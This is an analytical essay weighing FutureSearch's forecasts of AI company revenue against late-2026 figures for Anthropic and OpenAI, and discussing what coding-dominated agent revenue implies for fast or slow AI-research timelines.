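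The second and third rows are illustrations. The 42% comes from applying coding's share of Claude use in 2025 to revenue, and the half for OpenAI is a guess. The true figure could also fall outside the range. It could be below the low end if Claude Code's share has fallen since February, and agents inside subscriptions could push it above 68%, although that would require nearly all business use to be agent work.

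FutureSearch's breakdown implies that agents would have a 37% share in August 2026, which is close to the middle of this range. But the published figures are consistent with any share from a third of that to almost twice it.

### Agents as the main source of revenue

Agents would have had to bring in $13.5 billion to supply most of the two companies' third-quarter revenue. If none of that came from Anthropic subscriptions or OpenAI consumers, it would be 73% of the companies' other revenue, which seems too high. Reaching the 37% share on the steady-growth path would take $9.9 billion, or 54% of that other revenue, which seems quite possible.

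The answer also differs between the companies. At Anthropic, agents would bring in most of the revenue if they accounted for 63% of metered revenue, or less if revenue from Claude Code's subscribers also counts. At OpenAI, practically all business revenue and some consumer revenue would have to come from agents. The claim is plausible for Anthropic, the larger company, and probably false for OpenAI, whose revenue FutureSearch was projecting. Since the prediction is for mid-2027, it could still come true at both.

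OpenAI's consumer business brought in about $5 billion in the quarter, or $20 billion annualized, which is already 38% more than the $14.5 billion FutureSearch assumed for mid-2027. If it kept growing at 20% a quarter, it would reach about $35 billion by the second quarter of 2027. If OpenAI also hit the projected total of $99 billion, with enterprise products and the API at their projected levels, agents would bring in about $42 billion, or 43% of the total. So OpenAI could reach the scenario's revenue without getting most of it from agents, because far more people than expected pay for a chatbot.

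### Work in many occupations

People in many occupations now use agents, but the revenue is still concentrated in software. Companies pay an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user without Claude Code, which is under 1.5% of a $60,000 salary. Agentforce and Sierra, the customer service products with the best figures, together earn about $0.5 billion a quarter, less than 2% of what Anthropic and OpenAI took in.

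What is known about Anthropic's biggest customers also suggests that demand comes from engineers. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, named the trading firm Jane Street as one of them. He also mentioned a rumor that Meta had at one point supplied as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. Both companies employ many programmers, but they can gain more than cheaper software. Patel thinks Meta uses the models to improve its advertising algorithms, and Jane Street can earn money from better trades. The coding work that Anthropic is paid for may therefore affect industries other than software, even if agents don't take over anyone's job there.

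FutureSearch's version of this claim looks behind schedule, because it forecast that five kinds of work would grow into a $62.6 billion business by June 2027 and only one of them is clearly large. In AI 2027, startups target almost every white-collar profession only after July 2027, so late 2026 is too early to call that version wrong. A market dominated by coding is roughly what one would expect while OpenBrain's customers have only Agent-1.

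### Prices and wages

The evidence mostly contradicts FutureSearch's claim that agents' prices depend on wages. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents by the token or in flat plans and have passed large cost reductions on to customers. The only pricing that resembles FutureSearch's idea is the charge per solved case in customer service.

But competition hasn't pushed prices down to the cost of computing either. Dylan Patel puts that cost at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and says Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. This is roughly consistent with Anthropic's accounts. The company took in $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent on computing in the second quarter. If half of that computing served customers, revenue was about $4.20 per dollar spent serving them.

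As a rough upper comparison, the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, supposed that a gigawatt could run the equivalent of a million white-collar workers who each earn $100,000. Their work would be worth $100 billion a year, or $100 million per megawatt. He thought this was surprisingly low and that fully human-level AI would be worth several times more. On his rough numbers, Anthropic charges three to five times what its computing costs and at most half of what the equivalent workers would earn. The comparison is loose because today's models can't do those workers' whole jobs, but it suggests that the best models earn a large premium, although customers keep most of the value, as his guest, Dylan Patel, argued.

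AI companies may be unable to charge salary-sized prices for agents because none has a lead like OpenBrain's. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates the gap between the top US companies at zero to two months, compared with three to nine months in the story. An employer that dislikes the price of one company's agent can wait a few weeks for another company to release one as good. Without a longer lead, sellers would have to agree among themselves to charge that much, which would be illegal in most countries.

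### API sales

The clearest miss is FutureSearch's expectation that the API would supply about 5% of revenue. Plain API sales would make up 5% of Anthropic's revenue only if 94% of its metered revenue came from agents. If only half came from agents, the other half would be worth about $27 billion a year, six times the API revenue projected for OpenAI in 2027.

FutureSearch was right that customers would switch suppliers and that prices would fall, but it underestimated how much more text customers would process at the lower prices. The growth of agents, which FutureSearch expected to overshadow the API, may well have caused much of the growth in API revenue.

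### Would a slower world look the same?

A prediction that comes true is good evidence for a scenario only if the alternatives made it less likely. The likelihood ratio expresses this. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = prior odds × P(observation | fast) / P(observation | slow).

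All the numbers in the following example are invented. Someone starts out believing there is a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) of a fast world, in which AI automates most AI research by the end of 2028. Each row shows what this person should believe after learning only the fact in that row.

| Observation | Probability in a fast world | Probability in a slow world | Likelihood ratio | New chance of a fast world |
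|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and metered use bring in two thirds of revenue | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 28% |
| Coding-agent revenue grows tenfold in a year | 60% | 30% | 2 | 40% |
| Agents in many occupations sell at prices close to wages | 30% | 3% | 10 | 77% |
| No such sales yet | 70% | 97% | 0.7 | 19% |

The 68% match would barely change this person's view, since most software companies sell mainly to businesses. Wage-like prices across many occupations would be strong evidence for a fast world, but their absence is only mild evidence against one, because they would probably come late even in a fast world. Multiplying the ratios in the first two rows would count some evidence twice, because fast growth in coding revenue is one reason business revenue is so large.

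The real disagreement is over how likely a slow world was to produce so much coding revenue. A case for a fairly high probability starts from the reasons coding came first, such as the ease of testing code and programmers' habit of trying new tools. None of them requires AI that can do research. The sums don't require it either. If 20 million programmers around the world had tools costing an average of $300 a month, the sellers would take in $72 billion a year, and every one of those programmers could still have a job. (The number of programmers and the price are hypothetical.)

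The speed of growth is harder to explain this way. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that software companies usually grow very fast for a year or two and then level off, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept more than doubling every year after reaching billions in revenue. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in a single quarter of 2026, an annual growth rate of about 8,000%. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a similar figure among the signs that AI progress had accelerated, though the episode also gives four reasons why human-level AI could still be far off.

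Growth at that rate never lasts long, so the choice of quarter matters. Anthropic's 47% growth in the third quarter corresponds to about 360% a year, which is still extraordinary for a company of its size but less than a twentieth of the spring figure. OpenAI's run rate didn't grow at all between September and November. If AI progress were slow, the spring figures would have been very unlikely, but the autumn figures much less so.

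### The case from the scenario's authors

When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, revenue was one of the few measures ahead of the scenario. OpenAI's run rate was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, while progress on all the quantitative measures averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. The graders also cited Claude Code, which had a run rate of more than $500 million by September 2025, as support for the scenario's passage about coding agents beginning to change their profession. In a later exchange on Second Thoughts, a reply that seems to come from one of the graders put revenue even further ahead of the prediction. For 2026, the scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue, and Sacra's estimate for Anthropic in October was $80 billion.

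The best argument for the scenario is its order of events, which resembles what Anthropic has done. OpenBrain first makes its models good at coding, then sells them, buys more computers with the money and uses the models' coding skills to speed up its research. On this view, a revenue mix dominated by coding is better evidence for the scenario than FutureSearch's even spread across occupations would have been, because coding is the part of the labor market that matters for AI research.

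However, in early 2026 the group rated revenue ahead of the scenario but AI's effect on software research behind it. The research rating was lower mostly because the group had reduced its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. Revenue can also slow research, since a company with impatient customers may assign its engineers and chips to serving them. FutureSearch cited commercial incentives among its reasons for expecting a later date than the scenario's.

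### Erdil and Barnett: ordinary work before research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI companies will earn most of their revenue from ordinary tasks, and that AI's effects will not come mainly through research. Between 1988 and 2022, public and private research and development raised US productivity by about 0.4% a year, while output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year, so research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. The United States also spends around 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. A company that does research captures only part of the benefit, which reduces what it would pay for an AI researcher.

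Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automating AI research alone would speed up AI very much, because researchers need computing for their experiments. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Below 1, the scarcer input eventually holds back output however much there is of the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. If the same value applied to researchers and computing, and both mattered equally at the start, then even an unlimited number of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would raise research output only by a factor of

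2^(σ/(1 − σ)) = 2^(0.7/0.3) ≈ 5.

This fits their claim that such an acceleration would fizzle out before reaching a tenfold improvement. They admit nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. If they are right, though, coding revenue matters more, because it pays for the chips that AI researchers can't replace.

Erdil and Barnett's last argument is that research jobs involve more than abstract reasoning. They judged that only six of medical scientists' 14 tasks required abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. An AI that could do the rest, including lab work and coordination with colleagues, could already do most other jobs. They therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it fully automates research.

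*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research might be automated early anyway. AI researchers have very high salaries, so even an expensive agent could be cheaper than a person. Failed attempts matter less in research because one good idea can make up for many bad ones, and few regulations require a human to do the work. AI companies also know the work well and have their own data on it. The author still thinks research automation is only more likely than not to matter most. A commenter adds that Erdil and Barnett treat jobs as either automated or not, and that their evidence of small gains from coding tools predates the really good tools.

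These two positions predict nearly the same share of revenue from agents. Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to make their money from ordinary work. FutureSearch does too, because in the scenario OpenBrain sells AI workers to other companies and keeps its best AI researchers for itself. Even a confirmed share of 66% for agents therefore couldn't show which position is right. The order in which occupations are automated could help show this, and so far it slightly favors the scenario. Spending on office and customer service agents is small, while METR estimates that Anthropic's models are already improving about twice as fast as before. Erdil and Barnett could answer that faster research is far from fully automated research, and that a bank's programming is ordinary work too.

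### Narayanan and Kapoor, and Dwarkesh Patel's reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason to expect slow change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Organizations have to change their procedures, training and rules before they benefit much from AI, and similar changes took factories decades after electricity arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of the work and spend more of their jobs supervising AI. They also warn that a large number of users is weak evidence of how much of their work those users do with AI.

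Much of the revenue mix looks normal in this sense. Employers pay for a metered tool, experts check its output, and occupations with messy data and no automatic tests lag behind. The growth of 35 million weekly agent users alongside a flat run rate at OpenAI is the kind of gap between users and use that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, which fits less well. Organizations that need decades to adapt raised their budgets in months. They might have done so without reorganizing much, by giving engineers a tool that works with their existing files and tests, in which case the slow work of reorganizing is still to come.

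Dwarkesh Patel also expected slow progress, but he called this explanation "cope" in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He argued that a skilled immigrant can start a new job almost immediately, and that an AI with a human worker's abilities would find it even easier because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel argued that AI companies earned only a tiny fraction of that because their models couldn't do the work. Above all, he thought, the models lacked people's ability to learn on the job without special training for each small task.

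Patel also argued that the companies' spending on training for web browsers, spreadsheets and slides would be strange if they expected to have an automated AI researcher soon. By this reasoning, revenue from office agents could count against a short timeline. But a company might also sell such agents to fund its research, and it only has to train a skill once to sell it to millions of people.

Patel put the gap between the companies' revenue and knowledge workers' wages at four orders of magnitude, which was too high even then. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run rate of about $29 billion at the end of 2025, so wages of $20 trillion were about 700 times as high. By autumn 2026 the run rate was around $130 billion, and the ratio had fallen to about 150. Patel expected AI companies to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. They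 have come close to that revenue years early, which supports his view that revenue can rise a lot before AI replaces most workers, but not his estimate of how long that would take.

In December 2025, he found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build human-level AI. In his August 2026 conversation with Dylan Patel, he still thought models were far from automating a white-collar worker's whole job. Yet the episode's description refers to AI companies shifting computing power from customers to training as self-improving AI "draws near".

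In April 2026, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* also moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031 for an AI that outperforms the best engineers at coding. It mentioned the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and the company's conflict with the US government, both of which resembled events in the scenario. Two of the scenario's authors had just brought their own forecasts forward by about a year and a half, because the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling every four months and coding agents impressed them in practice. None of these forecasters gave the revenue mix as a reason.
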